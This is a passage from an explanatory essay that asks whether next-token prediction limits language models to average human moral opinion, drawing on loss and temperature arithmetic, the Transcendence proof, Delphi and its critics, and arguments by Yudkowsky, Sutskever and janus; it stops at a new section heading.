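# Whether next-token prediction limits language models to average human moral views

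## How prediction is trained, and what an average moral view would be

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. Before a company trains such a model to answer questions politely, the model learns to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, including arguments about murder, meat-eating, divorce and taxation.

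People disagree about whether this training limits how good a model's moral judgment can be. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told New Humanist in 2024 that "mirroring statistically common patterns is all that these systems ever do", and that such a mirror can reflect only the past. On that view, a model's moral opinions can be no better than the typical opinion in its training text. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asked whether the difficulty of predicting the internet's text stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. Those who think it doesn't argue that an accurate predictor has to model every author, including the most insightful, and that the right prompt can then draw on the better ones. Others note that a crowd's pooled judgment often beats that of its members, and expect something similar from a model trained on a crowd's writing.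 Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues instead that prediction is how training shaped the model, and that we can infer little from it about what goes on inside, just as evolution shaped human brains for reproduction but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction.

### Predicting the next word

The training is called next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates it with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next word in the real text is "all".

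The training procedure now computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Here the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the next word had been "that", it would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The procedure averages these penalties over a long run of text, adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the average, and moves on to more text. No one has to label the text, because the next word is the answer. Most of the text comes from the web, with some more carefully chosen material added.

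This penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual text approaches zero, so a model is penalized heavily for ruling out something that then appears. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls the loss a "coverage metric" because a low score requires the model to leave room for rare texts as well as common ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows that the average loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) plus a constant that the model cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and exaggerating those frequencies raises it.

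Producing text is a separate step, in which a program picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, gets new probabilities from the model and repeats. Whoever runs the program decides how it picks. Always taking the likeliest word gives generic and repetitive prose, according to Jurafsky and Martin, while drawing strictly in proportion to the probabilities gives strange sentences, because the many odd words with tiny probabilities add up. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. At temperature 1, the probability of "all" stays at 0.44. At 0.5 it rises to 0.59, at 0.1 to 0.95, and near 0 the program takes the likeliest word every time.

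### A hundred texts on one practice

Suppose a body of training text contains 100 passages about keeping hens in small cages. In 70 of them, the writer calls the practice acceptable. In 25, the writer calls it wrong without giving reasons. In the other five, the writer argues carefully that it is wrong and answers the usual defences. Suppose also that the text before the verdict gives no hint of which kind of passage it is.

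A perfect predictor gives these three continuations probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and its average penalty is about 0.75. A predictor that gives the common view too much probability, with 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, has a higher average penalty of about 0.90. If a predictor gives the five careful passages no probability at all, its penalty is infinite the first time one appears. Training therefore pushes the model to predict the careful passages at their true frequency of one in twenty.

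What a user sees depends on the temperature. Treating each kind of passage as a single choice, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Continuation | Passages in the text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | 70 | 70% | 88.3% | 99.997% |
| "Wrong", no argument | 25 | 25% | 11.3% | 0.003% |
| "Wrong", argued carefully | 5 | 5% | 0.5% | practically 0 |

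At temperature 1 the model behaves like a lottery over the 100 passages. Ask it 100 times and about 70 answers will approve, and about five will contain the careful argument. Near 0 it approves every time, and the careful argument is still in the model but never comes out. (Real answers run to many words, and temperature acts on each of them, so practice is messier than the table.)

Neither result is an average of the opinions. Put the verdicts on a scale where 0 is perfectly acceptable and 10 is gravely wrong, with the approving passages at 0 and the other 30 at 10. The mean is 3, or a bit objectionable. No passage takes that position, and the perfect predictor never produces it. At temperature 1 it answers 0 or 10, and near temperature 0 it answers 0. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows formally that training averages the writers' probability distributions. Low temperature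 then turns that mixture into something close to a majority vote. So an ideal predictor, at least, does not blend everyone's ethics into a moderate position.

There is some evidence that real models come close to the ideal in one respect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked questions of models that had been through prediction training only. They sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. The share of samples that gave the most common answer was a good guide to how often that answer was right. When the share was 70%, for example, the model was right about 70% of the time. The pattern held for short answers across models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Those questions had correct answers, so the finding supports the 70/25/5 picture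 only indirectly. A more direct test would use questions on which the text itself is split.

### Whose average?

The word "average" hides several different things in this debate, and quite a lot of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The mean is the 3 on the scale above. The majority view is the one that more than half of people hold. The median person is the one in the middle of a ranking, which can be by opinion or by skill. When the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of language models is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human", he meant skill. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* likewise supposes that current systems are probably more adept than "the median human". A person can hold the majority view and reason about it far better than the median person does, and so could a model.

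Prediction training works directly on only one of these, the view most frequent in the corpus, meaning the body of training text. That need not be the majority view even among the people who wrote the text. Suppose one columnist wrote 50 of the 70 approving passages about hens and everybody else wrote one passage each. The 100 passages then have 51 authors, of whom 21 approve and 30 condemn, but a perfect predictor still gives "acceptable" a 70% probability. People who write nothing that reaches the web don't count, however many there are.

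The imbalances in real training data are large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected that its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment when it could only represent what that group thought. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys and found that the models made most topics look more acceptable, and less disputed between cultures, than the surveys do. The models leaned towards the liberal outlook typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Multilingual models did no better, so adding languages is evidently not enough to make a corpus representative of humanity.

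Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a moral psychology questionnaire to models from most of the large providers. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative group of people, and the more capable models differed more. This seems to count against the claim that models end up with the average view, but the result is hard to interpret because the largest providers' models have usually had a good deal of training after the prediction stage.

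### What happens after prediction

A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it continues documents. An explainer from the University of New Mexico gives the prompt "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" to both the base version and the assistant version of one small model. The base version continues the text because nothing marks the prompt as part of a conversation. Post-training, which means further training on example answers, human ratings or other rewards, turns a base model into an assistant that replies.

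Post-training also changes which opinions a model expresses. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of reward training. The base model's probability for each answer is multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the base model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the answer with the higher reward ends up with 73% of the probability when β is 10 and 99.3% when β is 50. In this way, a view held by a slight majority of raters can become the one the model expresses almost every time.

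The effect can run in any direction. Raters who liked the five careful passages about hens could make that argument the assistant's standard reply, and raters who found it preachy could make it rare. An unusually good or bland moral answer from an assistant may therefore reflect its raters more than prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that larger models agree with people's overall preferences in self-driving-car dilemmas but express them almost deterministically, whereas people's own answers are graded. This pattern may not come from prediction either, since low temperature or post-training would produce it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction training with rewards systematically broke the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

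Base models therefore give the clearest evidence of what prediction does by itself, though that evidence is less clear than it used to be. Varun Singh, who leads pre-training at Arcee AI, argues in his 2026 talk *The Base Model is Dead* that developers now design the prediction stage around the reasoning and software tasks that come later, instead of simply training on a broad sample of the internet.

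### What would count as better

Claiming that a model's moral judgment is better than average requires a standard, and philosophers do not agree on a moral theory that would supply one. Agreement with ordinary people is inadequate because they can be wrong. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw an analogy with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. There are three other standards, and a utilitarian and a Kantian could use any of them without first resolving their disagreement.

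One yardstick is agreement with judgments that later became settled. If a model trained on text from a past period sided with the few who condemned a practice that nearly everyone now condemns, that would count in its favour. But people can settle on a wrong view. In 1927, the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, and eugenics was respectable among educated Americans. Someone applying this yardstick then would have rated the Victorian advocates of selective human breeding highly.

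Specialists can also assess the answers. Moral philosophers or clinical ethicists grade them, or list the considerations that a good answer should mention. This sets a higher standard than comparison with the general public, which Kilov and colleagues call a "relatively low bar". But specialists overlook things too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examined the grading lists from a major earlier evaluation and found that models received no credit under them for some reasonable lines of thought.

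The last yardstick is consistency together with responsiveness to reasons. A good judge gives the same verdict on two cases that differ only in irrelevant ways, and a different one when a morally important fact changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated text to everyday scenarios. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the verdict "it's wrong" an average probability of about 12% on the plain scenarios and 33% when the unrelated text was negative in tone. Responsiveness to reasons, however, is easy to fake in words. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes the name "moral ventriloquism" for a suspected failure in which some models pick up the phrases of mature moral reasoning in post-training without the reasoning behind them.

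The hardest cases for any of these are moral blind spots, which are serious moral errors that most people of a period share and do not notice. An article from Kozminski University uses the phrase in a weaker sense, for moral issues in a text that the average annotator misses. This happens in more than half of the texts that contain such issues. Those are individual lapses that the annotator's own society would recognise once somebody pointed them out, whereas hardly anybody is around to point out a blind spot in the stronger sense.

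For example, Matthew Hale's treatise on criminal law, printed in 1736, stated that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, and English courts kept some form of the rule until the House of Lords abandoned it in 1991. For much of that time, most people seem to have thought the rule needed no discussion. But John Stuart Mill attacked the husband's legal power over his wife's body in *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, so text from the period included the objection, though far more writing took the rule for granted.

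## The case that imitation yields typical moral opinion

Someone who thinks that prediction limits a model to ordinary moral opinion can grant the model unlimited capacity, unlimited text and perfect predictions. They argue that even then, it would only be predicting what people write about right and wrong. Most English writing of 1870 took a husband's legal power over his wife for granted, so a perfect predictor of that writing would mostly take it for granted too.

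### What a perfect predictor scores

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call Proposition 1. Suppose three authors answer the same yes-or-no moral questions and, by some agreed standard, are right 50%, 60% and 90% of the time. Each answer in the training text comes from one of the three, picked at random with equal odds, and the text doesn't show which one. The answers in the text are then right (50 + 60 + 90)/3 = 66.7% of the time.

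The ideal predictor gives each answer the same probability as it has in the text, so at temperature 1 it is right about 67% of the time. In general, if the authors' scores are R₁ to Rₖ, the predictor's score is their average, (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k, which can't be higher than the best author's score. In the example, the best author scores 23 points higher than the model, and more text from the same three people would not close the gap.

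The proof assumes infinite data and a model that can represent any function, so poor training can't explain the limit. The result holds for any moral standard, as long as the same standard applies to every author and each answer is marked separately. A utilitarian and a Kantian would give the three authors different marks, but each would score the model at the average of their own marks.

Judging several answers together can be even harsher on a model. Suppose one author condemns both of two cases that differ in no important way, and another author, who writes just as much, accepts both. A model that samples a verdict on each case separately gives mismatched verdicts half the time, so it is less consistent than either author.

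However, the average score can differ from the median author's score. In the example, the median author scores 60%, so the model beats two of its three sources. If the sources had scored 50%, 85% and 90%, the model would have scored 75% and done worse than two of them. Whether the average is above or below the median depends on whether a subject has a few outstanding judges or a few terrible ones, and it is hard to know which is true of moral writing.

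Some of the assumptions matter much more than others. Equal odds turn out to be harmless. If the author who is right half the time writes eight answers in every ten, and the other two write one each, the model scores 55%, which is worse than before and still below the best author. But the proof also assumes that all the authors answer all the questions. Imagine a nurse and a farmer who are each right 90% of the time about their own work and 50% of the time about the other's, so that each scores 70% across both subjects. If they write only about what they know, the text is right 90% of the time on both subjects, and a model that predicts it perfectly beats them both. Zhang and colleagues accept that their result may fail once the likely author varies with the question, and they leave the analysis to future work. (Anyone who has read the comments under a news article will doubt that people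 write only about what they know.)

The proof also leaves out any clues in the text about who is writing, which are the starting point of the opposing position. It covers only temperature 1, and chess models in the same paper outplayed every source of their training games at low temperature. But a low temperature helps little with a moral blind spot, because the most likely answer there is the mistake, and the model repeats it every time.

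One reply is that the proof is correct, but 67% is an expected score over many answers, and each single answer is something that one of the authors could have written. As with the 100 passages about hens, sampling at temperature 1 amounts to picking an author at random and letting that author write, because the probabilities of the successive words multiply to give the probability of the whole passage. One time in three, the user hears from the author who is right 90% of the time. Over ten tries, the chance of hearing from that author at least once is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%.

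The limit to average moral views affects a user who takes the model's first answer more than one who samples ten and keeps the best. But someone has to recognise the best answer. A reader in 1870 who sampled ten answers about marriage might well have thrown away the one that sounded like Mill.

### Rare insight in a model of limited size

Real models have a fixed number of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and can't learn everything. Another argument for the position rests on this limit and on how the loss adds up.

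Suppose an original moral argument appears in one passage in a million, and learning to predict it well would cut the total penalty on that passage by 100, a large reduction. Averaged over all passages, the reduction is 0.0001. If a slightly better grasp of where commas go would cut the penalty by 0.001 on every passage, it would lower the average ten times as much. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty, so a small model uses its capacity on commas, common phrases and common opinions, and learns the rare argument last, if at all.

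The loss heavily penalizes a model for ruling out a view that then appears, but the model can avoid this penalty without learning the arguments for the view. In the example of the 100 passages about hens, it only has to leave some probability for the verdict "wrong", and doesn't have to learn how the five careful passages reach it. A limited model could put the right probability on moral dissent and still express it only in slogans.

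The argument is about the order in which a model learns things, but that order doesn't limit what models can learn, since a larger model learns more. Models also probably don't learn insights one at a time. A careful argument about hens involves finding an exception to a rule, answering an objection and treating like cases alike. The same skills help a model predict the many court judgments, philosophy papers and newspaper columns in its training data. Once a model has these skills, it may need to learn very little more to reach the rare conclusion.

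An insight appears in the text more often than the small number of people who first had it would suggest. Later writers quote, reprint and paraphrase Mill, for example, and set essays on him. But this helps only with insights that later generations came to admire. If most people today share some serious moral error, nobody is yet reprinting the few who object to it, and the frequency argument still mostly applies to their views.

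### Predicting the answers, mistakes included

Kilov and colleagues use a mathematical analogy to make the same point without assuming anything about capacity. Suppose 60 people in 100 say that 8 divided by a half is less than 8, when the answer is 16. A perfect predictor of those people gives the wrong answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, and every time near temperature 0. The error doesn't come from poor prediction, so improving prediction can't fix it. The model's objective is to match what people say about division, whether or not they are right.

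In mathematics, somebody would soon notice the mistake, but in ethics the people who check the answers may share it. This makes the analogy more worrying in ethics than in its original setting.

But the analogy describes a model that learns from a survey, whereas the web also contains textbooks, marking schemes and explanations of why dividing by a half doubles a number. Reliably predicting the next line of a worked solution requires getting the arithmetic right. A model trained on all of this learns both the common error and its correction, and the prompt affects which one it produces. Moral questions are harder because readers disagree about which texts contain the corrections. For example, nothing in the text of 1870 identified *The Subjection of Women* as a correction to common opinion.

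Kilov and colleagues add some evidence that models don't predict people perfectly. They cite earlier work in which models scored at a "superhuman" level on sets of ethical questions yet made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The researchers in that work could also flip a model's verdict by rewording a scenario without changing its moral content. These findings are a serious criticism of the models, but they don't support the claim that imitation holds models at the human average, since an accurate imitator would not make mistakes that humans rarely make.

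### The first measurements

Researchers began comparing models' moral judgments with people's before chatbots were common. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues studied BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words in English books and Wikipedia rather than to predict the next word. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and had the model convert each question into a long list of numbers. The direction along which these lists varied most ran from things one should do to things one shouldn't, and the researchers called it the model's "moral direction".

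Any phrase then gets a score based on its position along that direction, scaled so that "kill people" gets −1. The researchers put the same questions to 29 students and to 234 people recruited online, who could answer only yes or no. The model's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online group's, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Action | Model | Students | Online group |
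|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT distinguished killing people from killing time, which is impressive given that nobody had trained it to make moral judgments. Schramowski and colleagues suggested that BERT may mimic "a specific mean or group of society", which is the typical-opinion position.

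The evidence for this view is weaker than the correlations suggest. The direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between the verbs. The match with people's answers also depended heavily on the researchers' choice of clearly good and clearly bad verbs. When they started from randomly chosen verbs, the match was moderate at best and sometimes absent. The two groups of people also disagreed about meat and guns. The model's low score for eating meat is more likely to be noise than a sign of moral insight ahead of the public's, because the same model gave helping old people an almost neutral score.

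### Delphi and its critics

Delphi was a much more direct test of imitation. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model of 11 billion parameters on some 1.7 million judgments from crowd workers. Users could type in a situation and get a verdict. For example, Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On judgments it had not seen in training, Delphi matched people 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model.

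Delphi's designers appealed to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to work out a procedure for ethics from the considered judgments of many people. Rawls later added a second part, in which principles of justice can overrule widely held beliefs. Delphi had only the first part, and its designers called the system a first step.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued that even if Delphi worked perfectly, its verdicts would match the distribution of answers in a poll of the people who supplied its data, and that nobody could reasonably expect more. Those people were mostly American and, where demographic details were available, overwhelmingly white. All the source datasets drew at least partly on Reddit, and several used a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel.

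They objected mainly to treating the crowd's view as the correct one. In 1907, Francis Galton described a contest in which the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the truth. Nobody can check the answer to a moral question the way they can weigh an ox, so they considered it a category error to treat an average of opinions as an estimate of the answer. They pointed out that in parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and that a model trained on those people's judgments could inherit the hostility. Societies that abandoned slavery did so because dissenters argued with the majority, and a fixed model of the majority's view gives dissenters nobody to argue with. They called the result "populism without democracy".

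The argument about Roma is the strongest part of this case, but it is in slight tension with the argument about the ox. Saying that the majority is wrong about Roma requires some standard other than majority opinion. Given that standard, it makes sense to ask whether pooled opinion matches it on some questions and not on others, even though nobody can measure morality as they can weigh an ox.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use on people, to find out whose moral opinions its answers reflected. The answers ranked personal autonomy above religious and communal values, which is typical of younger Americans, and put the most weight on avoiding harm and being fair, as American liberals tend to. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none of the statements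 that allow harming someone for a greater good. These results fit what researchers know about American crowd workers, who are younger and better educated than the US population.

Fraser and colleagues found some inconsistencies, as they had expected from averaging over different annotators. The questionnaires also did not suit Delphi well. On one, Delphi at first agreed with every statement and every rephrasing of it, so the researchers had to write milder opposing statements to detect any differences between its values.

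Delphi's results are decent evidence that a model trained on one group's judgments ends up with that group's morality. According to Talat and colleagues, three crowd workers judged whether each free-text verdict was plausible, and the majority vote became the correct answer. Delphi would therefore have lost a mark for being wiser than its annotators on a question, so the results can't show that it was unable to do better.

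Some of Delphi's worst answers were also presumably nothing like its annotators' views. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats two that the designers reported. Delphi called genocide wrong but "okay" if it creates jobs, and it called torturing a cat "okay" if others don't see it. Delphi gave these answers because it imitated people badly, and a better imitator would have done better.

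The same article separates easy questions from hard ones. Delphi's training judgments were relatively uncontroversial. The Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars, asked people whom a car should hit when it must hit somebody, and ordinary people aren't reliably good at questions like that. The article concludes that one shouldn't expect a system trained on such answers to outperform a typical human. It is more optimistic about easy questions, and attributes Delphi's failures to its trouble with irrelevant details rather than to learning from a crowd.

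Jiang and colleagues had taken GPT-3's 60.2% as a sign that models don't learn right from wrong from web text and must be taught it explicitly. Later work makes this doubtful. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested four base models on 2,024 items from Delphi's collection. Asked directly, the smallest Llama model did barely better than guessing, and the largest got about 75%. The researchers then had each model label many claims at once as true or false, without any human labels. A search program looked for a set of labels that had no contradictions and that the model could best predict from one another. With this method, all four models reached at least 81%, matching or beating chat models further trained on human labels.

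This gives some support to the typical-opinion position, since it means that predicting ordinary text is enough to learn much of the public's everyday morality. But the benchmarks again consist largely of cases on which people agree. ETHICS, one of the sources of Delphi's data, excludes ambiguous items by requiring strong agreement among annotators, for instance four out of five. A thoughtful philosopher would give nearly all the same answers as the public, such as that it is wrong to quit without notice or shoot at a stranger, so a model's agreement with the public on these benchmarks is little evidence that its views are merely typical.

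### A correlation of 0.95

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's on 464 short scenarios from five published psychology papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving somebody from an oncoming car. The researchers showed the model 16 other scenarios as examples before it rated these. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human rating, and the correlation stayed above 0.93 for men and women and across age groups in the collection where they could check. They also tested whether the model had memorised the scenarios and concluded that it had not.

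They cautioned that this was "just one anecdote". They also thought moral scenarios might be unusually easy to predict, because so much depends on plain features such as whether somebody meant to do harm and whether there was a victim.

A correlation of 0.95 still allows complete disagreement on some scenarios. A judge could give exactly the public's rating on 452 of the 464 scenarios and exactly the opposite rating on the other 12. If the public's ratings are spread evenly around zero and the 12 are typical in strength, the correlation is 1 − 2 × 12/464, or about 0.95. Those 12 could be the judge's mistakes or the public's blind spots. The correlation is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish a faithful copy of public opinion from a moral reformer who agrees with the public on most scenarios.

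Dillion and colleagues describe two kinds of disagreement between GPT-3.5's moral judgments and people's. People condemned coaches who root for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers attribute both to competing intuitions, such as loyalty and good sportsmanship, that a model may struggle to represent. A pacifist would explain the second disagreement differently. The ratings don't establish either explanation, and two examples are too few to tell whether the model fell short of ordinary opinion or improved on it.

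Their paper started an argument about a separate but related question, whether models could replace people in psychology experiments. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable. A much larger claim was later made for Centaur, a model trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Its developers said it could predict behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) offers counterexamples. If the critics are right, models don't reliably reproduce ordinary human judgment even when researchers train them to do it, which makes it harder to read the early correlations as a sign that models settle at the human average.

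One observation by Dillion and colleagues counts against the reply about sampling. They say that language models learn from many people but tend to collapse the variety into "a single modal opinion", so a model can stand in for only one participant, however many times a researcher questions it. Such a model would give the most common view every time, and the careful minority's view would never appear. But they tested a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had already post-trained on human ratings, and such training is known to sharpen a slight preference into a near-certainty. The collapse may well come from that training, and researchers could check by sampling a base model at temperature 1 and looking for the minority views.

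## The case that good prediction requires modelling the best authors

Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor only matches the average of its sources, but their proof leaves out clues about who is writing. Real text is full of these clues. Spelling, vocabulary, the place of publication and the way a writer treats opponents all help to identify the author, and a model that uses them predicts the next word better than one that ignores them. People who reject the typical-opinion position start from this argument, and some think a good predictor can go further than any author in its training data.

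### Working out who is writing

Suppose 5% of the authors in a body of text reason carefully about moral questions, as in the five careful passages about hens. Suppose also that these authors are ten times as likely as the others to state the best argument against their own view early in a passage.

Before any text appears, the odds that the author is careful are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When the feature appears, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) multiplies those odds by ten, to 10 to 19, which is a probability of about 34%. If a second, equally strong feature appears, independent of the first, the odds become 100 to 19, or about 84%.

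The last column of the table shows how often an ideal predictor at temperature 1 would give the right verdict, assuming that careful authors do so 90% of the time and everyone else 60% of the time.

| Features seen | Odds that the author is careful | Probability | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% | 61.5% |
| One | 10 to 19 | 34% | 70.3% |
| Two | 100 to 19 | 84% | 85.2% |
| Three | 1,000 to 19 | 98% | 89.4% |

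Training rewards a language model for behaving as if it had done this calculation, though no programmer writes the calculation into it. When a careful author is writing, a predictor that gave this a 5% chance gets a penalty of 3.0, while one that used both features gets 0.17. Using the features also lowers the average penalty over all passages. If half of the careful authors and 5% of the others show the first feature, using it cuts the average penalty for guessing the kind of author from 0.199 to 0.162, or by nearly a fifth.

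Knowing what sort of person is writing helps a model predict commas, word choice, sentence length and the writer's next objection, so learning to infer the kind of author improves prediction on almost every passage. This partly answers the argument that a small model would spend its capacity on commas and never learn rare moral insights.

The table's probabilities are too high for two reasons. An author who states the best argument against her own view will usually answer it, so the answer adds little independent evidence. If the two features always occurred together, seeing the second would leave the probability at 34%. Truly insightful authors are also rarer than one in twenty. If only one in 1,000 is insightful, two features raise the probability to 9%, and a third is needed to reach 50%. A page of prose may well contain that much evidence, but a one-line question usually doesn't.

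The last column also never exceeds 90%. A predictor that works out who is writing can match the best kind of author in its data, but it needs something else to do better.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting text sometimes takes more ability than writing it, so training keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached the writer's level. The example comes from arithmetic rather than ethics. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as 8,051, 83, 97. The person who made the list picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a moment. A model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8,051, which is much harder. With very large primes, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, and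 Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it either.

His other examples are closer to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports how an experiment turned out, and a news story reports the day's events, which may have surprised everybody. People spend hours or days writing a text that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

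Some of this applies to morals too. Many bad moral judgments rest on false beliefs about what a practice does to people. An official inquiry into a children's home describes what happened there, and a model that predicts such reports well has to learn something about what happens to children in such places. Many people who defended these homes in writing never knew this. Facts alone won't settle what is right, but a judge who knows them has an advantage over most authors.

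Yudkowsky also discusses human errors like those in the example where 60 people in 100 get 8 divided by a half wrong. He says that models learn to predict errors, which is different from making them. Someone who can foresee exactly which mistakes you will make understands both the subject and you. If she then plays you on stage, mistakes included, her performance doesn't show that she is as error-prone as you are. In the same way, a model could predict perfectly that a writer in 1870 would take a husband's authority for granted and still be able to express other views.

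In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a predictor could become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its useful thinking in order to predict what people write, or by predicting what people write. For example, someone could ask a model directly how a news story will end, or ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people have written down.

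A model that reasons well about ethics by copying the written reasoning of careful people needs enough of that reasoning to copy. It could apply Mill's style of argument to a case Mill never considered, which would be more than most people do. But it might not find a kind of argument that nobody had written. Christiano expected copying to matter less as models approached perfect prediction, and thought that how much it mattered before then was an empirical question.

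### Going past the best author

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, saying that you could ask a smart enough model, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" He said such a person might not exist, but he thought there was a good chance the model could extrapolate how one would behave. When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever said it would come from "the data of regular people."

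He reasoned that predicting people well means learning what produces their behaviour, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. Once a model has learned how a characteristic changes what people do, it can apply that knowledge to a combination of characteristics that nobody has. He added that this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Some authors who write about assisted dying have nursed a dying parent, some understand pain medicine, some know the law, and some are unusually fair to people they disagree with. Very few have all four characteristics. A model that had learned how each one affects what people say might be able to predict what an author with all four would say, and that author might well give better advice than anyone in the training text.

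In the essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus made the broader claim that the upper limit of what a model can learn from a set of texts is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than the ability of the most capable author. Janus compares a predictive model to the laws of physics, which govern the motion of a clever animal and of a rock without being either one. On this view, the model is the rule that generates text, and the characters in the text are things the rule produces. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) quotes this claim and disputes it.

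"Conditional structure" means roughly what follows from what. Imagine that one group of authors describes the nerves of fish, another describes how pain works in mammals, and a third argues that pain matters whoever feels it. None of them discusses whether angling is wrong. A model that has learned all three groups' writing well might still give a reasonable probability to the argument that connects them, because an author who knew all three subjects could be expected to make that argument. The conclusion could then be drawn from the text even though no text states it. Janus acknowledges that getting such knowledge out of a model may not be easy.

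Two commenters on Yudkowsky's post used chess to discuss whether a predictor could surpass every author. One, titotal, imagined a future model trained on every chess game between humans and none played by computers. Titotal thought it would learn to play like people, even like Magnus Carlsen at his best, but would still lose to Stockfish, a program designed to win. The other, Tom Shlomi, replied that text often gives the outcome before the events. If game records name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor can be told that White wins and might then play White better than any human. Titotal couldn't rule out that such a model would beat the best human, but still called it pattern-matching on human games and thought a program that aims to win would be much more efficient.

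Titotal's objection about efficiency seems right for chess, where we can build the better program. No comparable program exists for ethics, so a model that has learned from people has less competition there. But Shlomi's trick depends on a record of who won, and Sutskever's question similarly depends on the model having learned a direction that leads from ordinary people towards wise ones. It is uncertain whether text marks its wiser authors clearly enough for a model to learn that direction. The word "wise" alone may not be enough, since many of the men whom Victorian writers called wise thought a husband's authority was natural.

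### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

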